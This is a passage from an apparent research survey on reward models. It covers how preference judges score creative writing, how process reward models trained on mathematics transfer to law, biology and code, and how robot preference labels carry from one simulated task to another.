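*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which a reward model has to pick the best of four stories. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Seven general score-only reward models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, with ArmoRM the best. WQRM, a reward model made for writing quality, scored 24.0%, so training on some kind of writing judgment is not enough by itself.

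Training on about 100,000 story pairs raised Qwen3 8B from 53.5% to 75.0% and Llama 3.1 8B from 24.3% to 61.4%. The best general judge, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. As in LitBench, a small model trained on stories did better than a much larger general one, but here this was true only of Qwen.

Most of the training labels were not human preferences, however. The labels for about 6,000 pairs came from how many people had read or upvoted each story. Another 30,000 or so pairs each contained a human-written story and a version that a language model had deliberately made worse, for example by changing the ending. In about 10,000 more, two language models continued a story, and the preferred continuation was from the model given the human author's version. A language model labeled the rest, more than half of the total.

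The test labels also came partly from language models. Four models graded the machine-written stories, and people then checked the resulting rankings, or ranked the stories themselves when the models strongly disagreed. This procedure may favor judges such as GPT-4o that rate stories similarly to the grading models. In another part of the test, the right answer was always a human-written story among machine-written ones. A model trained on 30,000 similar pairs could do well on that part by recognizing human writing.

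A best-of-n experiment avoids that problem because Llama 3.1 70B wrote all the stories, 16 for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked them. When Xia and colleagues compared their trained models' choices with those of other reward models, their own models picked the lower-ranked story in fewer than 30% of cases. The training had therefore taught the models more than how to recognize a human author.

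### Better general judges and mixed training data

Reward models that score well on general benchmarks do not reliably score well on stories. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six open reward models on LitBench and found accuracies from 57.4% to 69.8%. UltraRM 13B had the highest accuracy on LitBench but the lowest of the six on RM-Bench, a general benchmark, at 57.2%. UniRRM 14B had the highest RM-Bench score, 82.7%, but scored only 63.1% on LitBench.

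Li and colleagues also trained two generative models on a mixture of 60,000 pairs. It included some of LitBench's training pairs along with judgments of code, mathematics, safety and general assistance. The table compares the results with LitBench's own training, in percent of test pairs:

| Model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Story pairs only | 58 | 78 |
| Qwen3 4B | Mixed pairs | 62.8 | 63.3 |
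| Qwen3 4B | Mixed pairs and human critiques | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Mixed pairs | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Mixed pairs and human critiques | 67.0 | 69.6 |

Training on the mixed pairs alone hardly changed the results, even though they included story pairs from the target task. The most likely reason is that pairs from other sources, which rewarded other qualities, diluted the story pairs. The training methods also differed. Fein and colleagues updated the whole model, while Li and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights.

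The critiques came from HelpSteer3, where annotators explained their choices between ordinary assistant responses. A second model learned from 12,000 of these explanations to list the points a good critique of a given pair should cover. During training, the reward model earned extra reward if it reached the right verdict and covered those points correctly. This raised Qwen's accuracy on WQ-Arena, another test of writing quality, from 56.1% to 61.2%. General data can therefore help somewhat with creative writing if it includes people's reasons as well as their choices.

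Newer general models have not solved WritingPreferenceBench. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models released by mid-2026 on 263 of its pairs. Qwen3 32B was the most accurate at 63.9%, while GLM-5.1 scored 59.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%. Giving the models explicit criteria raised GPT-5.2's score by 4.6 points but left the average almost unchanged, at just under 58%.

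Some of these judges scored low partly because the order of the texts influenced their choices. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the text in the same position both times for 62% of the pairs. Each such pair counts as half right, so the model's overall score implies an accuracy of about 72% on the remaining pairs. A developer could keep only the pairs where a judge chooses the same text in both orders, but would lose most of the labels.

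### When written reasoning helps

LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench seem to disagree about generative reward models. In LitBench, Fein and colleagues found that a generative model trained to answer only "A" or "B" did about as well as the best score-only model. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained it to write out its reasoning first by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 picked the more popular story only 70% of the time, so its explanations may have taught the smaller model poor reasons.

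Whether reasoning helps a judge appears to depend on how the judge learned to reason. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, first trained Qwen3 32B on 21,000 LitBench pairs to answer without reasoning, and it matched the votes 79% of the time. They then used its verdicts as labels for smaller judges. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with those labels 60.0% of the time before training and 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning. It reached 83.2% with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Reasoning judges trained this way were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size tested.

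The more accurate judges were usually worse for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues used online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choice between them. In seven of eight comparisons, the answer-only judge led to a better policy at its peak, according to the 32-billion-parameter model. With a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the best policy reached an Elo rating of 961 with the answer-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. (Elo ratings, best known from chess, are calculated from the results of pairwise comparisons.)

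This ranking may favor answer-only judges, because the 32-billion-parameter model is itself an answer-only judge. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, held-out accuracy was a poor guide to which judge to use for training, and some checkpoints of the reasoning judge trained better policies than the final one despite being less accurate.

### Error detection or varied taste

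Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models trained on general preference data mainly learn to detect errors. Another explanation is that readers' tastes may vary too much for any single criterion to predict their choices. Training on story judgments should help if general data merely lacks the right criterion, but it should achieve little if readers don't share one.

The 20-point improvement on LitBench therefore supports the first explanation. Fein and colleagues also studied what voters preferred. A simple linear model using features such as introspection, emotional resonance and shifts in tone predicted 61.2% of held-out choices. When the researchers read 50 pairs, the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while the losers tended to be dry or confusing. Grammatical errors were not typical of the losing stories, which may be why a reward model trained to find errors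 has so little evidence for choosing between stories.

However, votes can hide a lot of disagreement. If each of 101 readers independently has a 60% chance of preferring story A to story B, a majority will prefer A about 98% of the time. A reward model could then predict nearly every majority and still agree with a single reader only 60% of the time. This may partly explain why LitBench's reward model did so much better on Reddit votes than on the choices of individual crowdworkers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that groups of readers consistently care about different features of a text. Differences in taste therefore limit how well one score can serve each reader, even if it predicts what a large audience will like.

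Even when people vote on creative writing, they may largely be rewarding general competence. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between chatbots' ratings from users' votes on creative writing and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This may be because more capable models write better, but they also make fewer mistakes and follow prompts more closely. A reward model trained on such votes could therefore still learn mostly to recognize competence.

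Neither explanation accounts for scores well below chance. A reward model that only detects errors should score near chance when there are none, and varied taste should also push accuracy toward chance. Yet QRM, one of the score-only models in the four-story test, picked the best story in 14.9% of 1,133 items, and o3 agreed with the Chinese labels on 42.0% of 600 pairs. With that many items, these results are unlikely to be luck. The models seem to have a consistent preference that conflicts with the labels.

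Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models prefer machine-written stories. The models were much worse at picking the best of four stories when it was human-written and the other three were machine-written than when all four were machine-written. Using one of these models to train a writing assistant could reward the assistant for sounding more like a machine.

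## Labels on mathematical reasoning reused in other subjects

Judging whether a solution is correct depends less on taste than judging whether a story is good. A step in a calculation or a legal argument is good if it is true and follows from what came before. If this shared criterion were enough for transfer, a reward model trained on labels for mathematical solutions should also be able to check solutions in law or biology.

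The labels in this case record whether each step of a solution is correct, not which of two responses someone prefers. People gave some of the labels, and programs or language models gave the rest.

### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, while an outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI collected PRM800K, the best-known set of human labels for training process reward models. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and labelers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A negative step was wrong or unreasonable, while a neutral one might be valid but unhelpful. The labelers knew the correct final answer, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step.

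The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current reward model, so that each label would correct a mistake the model had missed. They admitted only labelers who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

A process reward model estimates the probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities, while most later work takes the lowest one:

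$$\text{score} = p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_T \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{score} = \min(p_1,\dots,p_T)$$

A solution whose three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 scores 0.68 by the first rule and 0.8 by the second.

The 2023 paper includes an early test outside mathematics. The researchers took questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, sampled 100 solutions to each, and had the reward models choose one. Majority voting, which needs no reward model, picks the most common final answer. These are the percentages of correct answers:

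| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics) | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |

The process reward model did best on every exam, but it beat majority voting by only five questions in chemistry and two in physics. Both subjects also involve a lot of calculation. Lightman and colleagues conclude only that their model can tolerate "a modest amount of distribution shift".

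### From mathematics to law and philosophy

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested process reward models much further from mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B wrote solutions to about 150 multiple-choice questions in each of 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro. Weighted majority voting then determined the answer to each question. Each solution counted as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the lowest score the reward model gave to any of its steps.

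Suppose three of five solutions to a law question give answer B, and the reward model's lowest step scores for them are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The other two give answer D, with lowest step scores of 0.9 and 0.6. B wins a majority vote by three to two, but D wins a weighted vote, which adds up these scores, by 1.5 to 0.6. If all five solutions had the same score, B would win the weighted vote too. Weighted voting should therefore do about as well as majority voting when the reward model's scores don't distinguish good legal reasoning from bad.

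The table shows the percentage accuracy of majority voting with 16 solutions per question, and the percentage points gained by weighting the votes. The best mathematics-trained model was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which learned from PRM800K. VersaPRM, the researchers' own model, also learned from labels in all 14 subjects.

| Subject | Majority voting | Best mathematics-trained model | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
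| Mathematics | 62.40 | +4.80 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +7.46 |
| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | +4.30 |
| Biology | 75.38 | +0.31 | +4.62 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.20 | +1.47 |

A gain of 0.34 points is about half a question, so the exact order of the subjects means little. The averages are more reliable. The mathematics-trained model gained an average of 1.55 points across chemistry, physics, engineering and computer science, but only 0.40 across the nine subjects furthest from mathematics. There was room to improve in those nine subjects, since VersaPRM found better answers among the same solutions.

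The comparison with majority voting matters because subjects differ in difficulty, so a lower score in another subject does not by itself show poor transfer. *GPRM* (2026) reports that a newer process reward model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.71 on mathematics and 0.58 on graduate-level science. Athene, a general reward model with 70 billion parameters, also dropped, from 0.79 to 0.59.

Labels on mathematics transferred well to programming. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one process reward model on mathematics and another on code, then used each to pick the best of eight programs. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, the mathematics-trained reward model did better on three of four benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, it raised accuracy from 14.2% for a single attempt to 22.6%, compared with 18.7% for the code-trained one.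 The mathematics labels came partly from people and the code labels from a language model, so better labels may explain the mathematics-trained model's advantage, but not why it worked on code at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that process reward models favor solutions with similar patterns of reasoning, whatever the subject.

### Labels made by a larger model

To train VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 solutions to each of 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions, with at most 500 questions per subject. They then used the larger Llama 3.1 70B to look for the first bad step in each solution. Its instructions included the correct answer and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps, based on those for PRM800K. It found a bad step in 47,163 of the 84,098 usable solutions.

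The researchers checked 90 of these solutions themselves. They agreed with 83% of the verdicts that a solution had no bad step and 70% of the verdicts that it had one. They estimate that about 75% of all the solutions are labeled correctly, and put PRM800K's accuracy at around 80%. Without the definitions and the correct answer in the instructions, agreement on the solutions labeled as fully correct fell from 83% to 7%.

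VersaPRM's gains might have come from familiarity with MMLU-Pro, because its training and test questions share a format and the same model wrote the solutions to both. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one reward model on only the mathematics data and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The second did better outside mathematics and slightly better even in mathematics, so the variety of subjects helped in addition to any benefit from the familiar format.

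VersaPRM started from a Llama model already trained on PRM800K. A version that started from ordinary Llama did worse in mathematics but about as well in the other subjects, so the human labels on mathematics added almost nothing in those subjects, and did no harm, once the reward model had labels from them. Starting from a Qwen model specialized in mathematics gave worse results than starting from Llama, which the researchers attribute to Qwen's weaker general knowledge.

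### Training on coherence between steps

*ContextPRM* (2025) proposes that process reward models transfer poorly because they learn facts about a subject instead of how one step leads to the next. An ordinary process reward model reads the question and all the steps so far. The paper's model, ContextPRM, reads only the question, the previous step and the current one, and learns to judge whether the transition between the two steps is sound.

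The researchers had GPT-4o mini relabel VersaPRM's training solutions by a stricter standard, under which a true statement could be labeled bad if it did not follow or was irrelevant. The new labels marked an error in 25% of the solutions previously labeled fully correct. They placed the first error earlier in 57% of the solutions already labeled as containing one.

In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, ContextPRM gained 6.5 points over majority voting, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM. (Zeng and colleagues had reported 3.3 for VersaPRM in the same subjects, using 16 solutions per question.) The new labels alone improved on VersaPRM by 0.84 points, the new input format alone by 1.07, and the two together by 4.3. In mathematics, the combination was 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM.

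The researchers also trained separate models, each on the labels from one subject, and tested them on all the subjects. Training on psychology gave an average gain of 3.6 points over majority voting, philosophy 3.4, health 2.9, physics 1.7 and history 1.2. They conclude that subjects with more logic transfer better than subjects with more facts. But psychology doesn't obviously involve more logic than physics. The paper's other explanation seems more likely for physics. All these models had already learned from PRM800K, so physics solutions probably added less.

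ContextPRM probably learned about more than logical flow, because its labels count factual errors as bad too. In one published example, a solution claims that the body needs the vitamin biotin to break down fatty acids, when the right answer is riboflavin. ContextPRM scored that step 0.01, and VersaPRM scored it 0.98. The false claim fits the surrounding text, so rejecting it requires some knowledge of biochemistry. Better use of such knowledge may explain part of ContextPRM's success.

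### Whether step-level scoring is the weakness

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the problem is scoring individual steps. They compared process reward models, which score individual steps, with outcome reward models, testing a score-only and a generative version of each. On mathematics, with PRM800K's labels, the score-only process model beat the score-only outcome model. Across the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, with Zeng and colleagues' labels, the two did about equally well. The generative outcome model did best overall and the generative process model did worst.

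One possible reason is that a process reward model has more chances to make a mistake on a long solution. If it wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps, independently of one another, a flawless solution with 5 steps passes 86% of the time ($0.97^5$), but one with 20 steps passes 54% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that a process reward model's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error need not grow.

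Their data support this better for the generative process model than for the ordinary one. Across subjects, average solution length correlated with the gain over majority voting at −0.61 for the generative model and −0.06 for the ordinary one. Length therefore explains little of the variation in the ordinary model's gains, and Zeng and colleagues tested only ordinary models.

Process reward models also handle self-correction badly. They are usually trained on the assumption that a solution cannot recover after a wrong step. In a set of human-labeled mathematics solutions, 15.3% contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer, and process reward models were especially poor at recognizing these answers as right.

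Noise in the labels may matter more. When the researchers deliberately reversed some of PRM800K's labels, the ordinary process model became much less accurate. Outcome labels for multiple-choice questions contain almost no noise, because a program can compare the final answer with the answer key. The comparison across subjects is therefore between models trained on nearly exact outcome labels and models trained on step labels that are wrong for perhaps a quarter of the solutions. It shows which kind of model a developer should train on the labels available, but not which would perform better if the labels were equally good.

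ContextPRM's results suggest that step-level scoring can still work well outside mathematics, but its labeling rule may have made it more like an outcome model. VersaPRM's data leaves out everything after the first bad step, while ContextPRM's data marks all later steps as bad too, including the final answer. Training on these labels may partly teach the model to recognize wrong answers.

Lee and colleagues also provide some of the clearest evidence that labels from one subject can help in another. They trained reward models on a single subject and compared their performance on that subject with that of models trained on all 14. The ordinary models did much worse when trained on one subject, so the other subjects' labels helped them. The generative models did only slightly worse, and sometimes better, when trained on one subject.

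### Exact labels from planning puzzles

If label noise were the main obstacle, perfectly accurate labels should transfer much better. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, made about a million such labels from planning problems, such as stacking blocks or pushing boxes through a maze. A planning program determined the reward for each action:

- An impossible action, such as lifting a block that has another on top of it, gets 0.
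- An action that makes the goal unreachable gets 0.25.
- An action that the best plan would have to undo by returning to an earlier state gets 0.5.
- A valid action that is not part of any best plan gets 0.75.
- An action that belongs to a best plan gets 1.

The researchers turned the actions into sentences and trained reward models on PRM800K with and without an equal amount of this data. They tested the models on MR-Ben, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions:

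| Model and training data | Mathematics | Medicine | Average of five subjects outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PRM800K | 47.5 | 23.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen, PRM800K and planning | 53.6 | 30.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen, planning only | 26.3 | 11.3 | 12.8 |
| Llama, PRM800K | 39.3 | 24.0 | 25.9 |
| Llama, PRM800K and planning | 44.4 | 35.5 | 35.7 |

The planning puzzles contain no medical facts, so the improvement in medicine cannot come from new medical knowledge. Pisano and Navigli suggest that training on the puzzles teaches a model to check whether each step is permissible, and that this skill carries over to ordinary reasoning. In a sample of 100 cases, they found that the models trained on planning were better at detecting errors in how a solution set up the problem.

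Part of the improvement comes from the model flagging errors more often. In medicine, Llama located the first error in 24.9% of flawed solutions after training on the planning data, up from 14.0%, but it also wrongly flagged errors in 38.1% of flawless solutions, up from 15.6%. The harmonic mean of its accuracy on the two groups still rose because its accuracy on flawed solutions had been so low. Adding the planning data also doubled the size of the training set, and the experiment didn't test adding the same amount of mathematics data instead.

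Although the planning data has exact labels, it did much worse alone than PRM800K alone, even outside mathematics. The researchers attribute this to the planning data's stiff, formulaic sentences. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) found similarly weak transfer from exact labels on symbolic puzzles to mathematics. With 20,000 examples, the average score for finding errors rose from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still low.

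Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had more success transferring exact labels in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. They used programs that check logic and proofs to label 40,000 reasoning steps. Training reward models on these labels improved their choice of solutions on average, including on tasks quite unlike logic or proofs. The models were competitive with others trained on human or automatic labels for mathematics. Exact labels can therefore replace human ones to some extent, but these results do not suggest that noise kept the human labels from transferring.

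### Knowledge, reasoning style or label noise

Label noise is the least likely explanation for the failure in law and philosophy. The same PRM800K labels worked in mathematics, and VersaPRM's labels, which were probably no more accurate, brought a large gain in law. Noise better explains why process reward models lose their advantage over outcome models when a language model supplies the step labels.

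A lack of knowledge is not a sufficient explanation either. VersaPRM's training included at most 500 law questions, too few to teach most of the law needed for the separate test questions. Much of that knowledge must already have been in Llama, but training on mathematics had apparently not taught the model to use it when checking a step.

The evidence points mainly to reasoning style, broadly meaning what steps look like in a subject and which mistakes are common. An error in a mathematical solution is often a faulty calculation or an invalid inference. In law or biology it may be a false statement in an otherwise sensible paragraph, like the one about biotin. Programs resemble mathematical solutions more closely here, which would explain why transfer to code succeeded. Differences in reasoning style would also explain why a few hundred questions per subject helped so much, since the model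 can learn the subject's typical steps and mistakes from them.

The weaker results from the Qwen model specialized in mathematics suggest that knowledge still limits what such training can achieve. Most of these reward models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models contain more knowledge. When a mathematics-trained reward model misses errors in another subject, it may lack the relevant facts, or it may not have learned to check for that kind of error. A direct test would be to put the facts in the prompt. If the model then caught the errors, missing knowledge was the cause.

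## Robot preferences carried from one physical task to another

A reward model built from a language model already contains some knowledge of law or biology before it is trained on any labels from those subjects. Robot reward models usually start with much less knowledge. Many are small networks whose only inputs are the positions of the robot's joints and of nearby objects, and preference pairs about pressing buttons contain no information about windows. Judgments of one physical task can therefore help with another only if the tasks share something that is reflected in these positions.

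### Comparing movements

In robotics, a preference pair usually consists of two short movements. A person watches two clips of a robot arm trying to close a window, for example, and picks the better attempt. The reward model scores every moment of a movement, reading the state $s_t$ (where everything is) and the action $a_t$ (what the robot does next). The Bradley-Terry model then applies to the total score $S(M)$ of each movement $M$:

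$$S(M) = \sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t), \qquad P(M_1 \succ M_2) = \sigma\big(S(M_1) - S(M_2)\big)$$

Each label covers a whole movement, so the reward model has to work out from many pairs which moments made the difference.

People often find these comparisons difficult. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) report in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that algorithms tend to select pairs of clips for which several reward models' predictions differ most, and that those clips can look identical to a human viewer. Most experiments avoid this problem by using scripted labels, where a program adds up the simulator's true reward for each movement and marks the one with the higher total as preferred. These labels are consistent and require no human judgments, but they reflect how a benchmark's designers defined success, which may differ from what the robot's user wants.

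### A starting point learned from ten tasks

Hejna and Sadigh trained one reward model jointly on ten tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles doors, windows, drawers and blocks. They used meta-learning, as Jia later did for language models, to find a starting point from which the reward model could adapt to a new task after a few comparisons. If $\psi$ stands for the model's parameters and $D_i$ for the pairs from source task $i$, training looks for

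$$\min_{\psi} \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

where $L$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $\alpha$ a step size. The first argument of the outer loss is the reward model after one small step of training on task $i$, so the total is low if one step is enough to fit each task. On a new task, the method returns to this starting point whenever new labels arrive and adapts again using all the target labels collected by then.

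The resulting policies succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all of the six new tasks, with 200 to 2,500 target labels depending on the task. PEBBLE, which learns each task from scratch, had needed about 20 times as many labels for similar results.

The source tasks used far more labels. Each of the ten tasks had 25 variations with 6,000 labeled pairs each, or 1.5 million pairs in total. A script generated all of these labels, so they took no human effort. If people had to supply them, the method would save at most 47,500 labels per new task, and a developer would have to train about 32 of the most demanding tasks before the labels saved outnumbered those collected for the source tasks.

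Hejna and Sadigh also tried the method with human labels on the target, using 36 to 100 comparisons per task. With one experienced user, it learned to close a window, which PEBBLE could not do. The result for closing a door was less clearly a success, because PEBBLE also made progress by slamming the arm into the door, while the pretrained reward model favored grasping the handle first. In a test with four users on a simpler reaching task, results worsened when fewer than 75% of a user's choices agreed with the simulator's true reward. The users were trying to communicate a goal that the researchers had set, so these tests provide little evidence about personal taste.

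The researchers expect adaptation to do worse than training from scratch (negative transfer) if a new task is very different from the source tasks, but they did not test this.

### From a small assembly to a model airplane

People have personal preferences about how to carry out a physical task, and these may be more stable across tasks than what counts as success. For example, some workers do the hardest steps first, while others leave them until last. *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a robot could learn such a preference from a short task and use it to predict the worker's next action in a longer one, so that it could fetch the right part in advance.

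Nineteen graduate students put together a simple object in six steps and a model airplane in 17, each in whatever order they preferred. The researchers learned from these demonstrations instead of from pairwise judgments. They described both tasks with the same six features. Two recorded whether an action used the same part or the same tool as the one before. The other four recorded physical and mental effort, each weighted toward either the start or the end of the task. Participants rated the effort of every action themselves. A person's reward for a state $s$ was then

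$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$$

where $\phi(s)$ contains the six features and $w$ that person's weights. An algorithm found weights that explained the order in the small assembly, and the researchers applied the same weights to the airplane. Someone who left the long bolt until the end of the first task would get a high weight for late physical effort, and the model would expect that person to leave the strenuous steps of the airplane until late as well.

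The transferred weights predicted 86.6% of the actions, compared with 54.3% for choosing at random among the possible actions. But random weights on the same six features predicted 82.8%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the choice of features and the constraints on the order of the steps, and a person's own weights added 3.8 percentage points. Those weights helped more at the beginning, when people still had a real choice. They predicted the first action for 11 of the 19 participants, while random weights were right a third of the time.

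Some errors came from considerations that did not arise in the small assembly. One participant, who usually did the mentally demanding steps early, left a propeller hub until the end, apparently because they feared the propellers would break during the remaining work. No weighting of the six features could have predicted this, because none of them describes fragility.

A later study with a real robot arm confirmed that transferred weights need correction. In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023) had 18 people build the same airplane while the robot fetched parts. The transferred weights alone predicted 76.9% of actions, and updating them after each wrong prediction raised this to 81.8%. Starting from random weights and updating them the same way reached 79.2%, so a few corrections during the task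 improved predictions more than the weights learned from the first task did. In a follow-up with ten people, they deliberately left out the feature for keeping the same part. Accuracy was 71% when the robot could only adjust its existing weights and 84% when it could ask which feature was missing.

### Matching movements by their distances

To use shared features, a designer must know in advance what matters in both tasks. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that matches a few labeled movements from one source task with unlabeled movements from the target task. It needs neither shared features nor target labels.

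Comparing a button-pressing movement directly with a window-opening movement makes little sense, because the numbers in the two descriptions refer to different objects. PEARL therefore measures distances only within each task. It calculates how far each source movement $x_i$ is from every other source movement, does the same for the target movements $y_j$, and looks for the match that best preserves these distances:

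$$\min_T \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|d_s(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\big|^2\; T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

Here $d_s$ and $d_t$ are the distances within the source and the target, and $T_{ij}$ is the strength of the match between $x_i$ and $y_j$. Within each task, the match strengths for every movement add up to the same total. This method is called Gromov-Wasserstein alignment. The ordinary Wasserstein distance, which DIAL uses, requires both sets to lie in the same space, but Gromov-Wasserstein compares only the distances within each set.

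Suppose the source task is pressing a button. Movement A presses it, B just misses and C swings away from it. The target task is opening a window, with three unlabeled movements X, Y and Z. The distances are:

| Source pair | Distance | Target pair | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | Y and Z | 1.1 |
| B and C | 3.0 | X and Y | 3.2 |
| A and C | 4.0 | X and Z | 4.1 |

Matching A with Z, B with Y and C with X preserves the distances almost perfectly. The squared differences add up to 0.06, compared with 1.86 for the next-best of the six possible one-to-one matches.

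PEARL then carries the labels over the match. Let $z$ be 1 if the second movement in a pair is better and 0 if the first is. The label for two target movements is a weighted vote of the source labels:

$$z(y_j,y_{j'}) = \sum_{i \neq i'} T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\; z(x_i,x_{i'})$$

In the example, A is better than B and B is better than C, so Z is better than Y and Y is better than X. In practice the matches are often partial. Suppose Y is matched 80% with B and 20% with A, and Z is matched 80% with A and 20% with B. Matching Z with A and Y with B turns the source preference for A over B into a vote for Z with a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The reverse matching gives a vote for Y with a weight of only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so Z is still preferred. PEARL rescales the votes to lie between 0 and 1 and rounds them to 0 or 1.

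PEARL's alignment works only if good and bad movements are arranged similarly in both tasks, which cannot be checked from unlabeled target movements alone. Suppose that, in the example, X actually opens the window, Y shifts it slightly and Z achieves nothing. The distances could be the same, so PEARL would still rank Z first and get all three labels wrong.

### Learning from labels that are often wrong

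Because many transferred labels are wrong, Liu and colleagues also changed the reward model. An ordinary one outputs a single reward for each moment. Theirs outputs a mean $\hat r_t$ and a standard deviation $u_t$ that represents uncertainty. During training it has to fit each label twice, once with the means and once with random draws:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}}(\hat r) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[L_{\text{BT}}(\hat r + u\,\epsilon)\big]$$

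where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. The model could avoid the second term's difficulty by setting every $u_t$ to almost zero, so a further penalty applies when the uncertainty falls too low. The noise probably makes it harder for the model to memorize individual wrong labels.

The researchers tested eight pairs of source and target tasks from Meta-World and two from Robomimic, another set of simulated robot tasks. The transferred labels were right 74.9% of the time on average. These are the average success rates of the resulting policies, in percent:

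| Labels and reward model | Eight Meta-World pairs | All ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Target labels, ordinary reward model | 91.7 | 83.8 |
| PEARL's labels, ordinary reward model | 76.5 | 71.2 |
| PEARL's labels, reward model with uncertainty | 84.0 | 78.1 |
| Labels from raw similarity, ordinary reward model | 38.1 | not tested |

Raw similarity compares source and target movements directly. Its labels gave poor results, which supports comparing distances instead. Direct comparison could not be used on all the Robomimic tasks because the descriptions of the two tasks can differ in length.

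PEARL's 78.1% is close to the 83.8% achieved with target labels, but the comparison slightly favors PEARL. The model that accounts for uncertainty did better than the ordinary one when labels were noisy, and the table doesn't include that model's result with target labels.

Liu and colleagues computed all of these preference labels from the true rewards in the source and target tasks, without human raters. An accuracy of 74.9% therefore means agreement with a programmed definition of success. Real raters would make mistakes, disagree with each other and perhaps care about things the program leaves out, such as how close the arm comes to a vase.

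The Meta-World source sets were also unusually clear because each had two movements from a policy that already performed the task and two from a random policy. The target movements came from earlier PEBBLE runs that had used 2,000 to 8,000 scripted labels on the target task, so they included movements by a policy that was learning to do it. A developer facing a completely new task would have no such collection.

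In an appendix, the researchers tested whether preferences transfer better between more similar tasks. They trained a network to compress each task's data into a short list of numbers, then measured the distance between these lists. This distance had a correlation of −0.67 with label accuracy, so closer tasks tended to have more accurate labels. A second measure, based on how well a model of one task reconstructs another, had a correlation of −0.43.

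Label accuracy depended mostly on the target task, so the correlations may largely reflect which targets are easy to label. Labels for opening a window were 87.0% accurate whether the source task was pressing a button or closing a faucet. With the same two sources, accuracy was 76.6% and 77.0% for opening a drawer, and 69.5% and 68.4% for sweeping a ball into a hole. Only closing a door showed a larger difference, 78.0% and 72.0%. However, Liu and colleagues report that PEARL gets worse when the tasks are very different, as in a set of simulated walking and running tasks.

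### Human labels on the source tasks

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, replaced the scripted source labels with 100 human judgments per task, usually from two or three source tasks. The raters were students and staff who had worked with robots. The method also aligns a learned representation of each pair of movements. One network turns each movement into a short vector, and a second encodes the difference between the two vectors in a pair. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment then matches source pairs with target pairs using these encodings, which are meant to keep what made one movement better and drop what is specific to the task.

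Training of the target policy starts with the reward model from the source tasks and keeps updating that model on pseudo-labels. A pseudo-label gets less weight if the matched source pairs have conflicting labels or if the target pair looks unlike anything in the source data.

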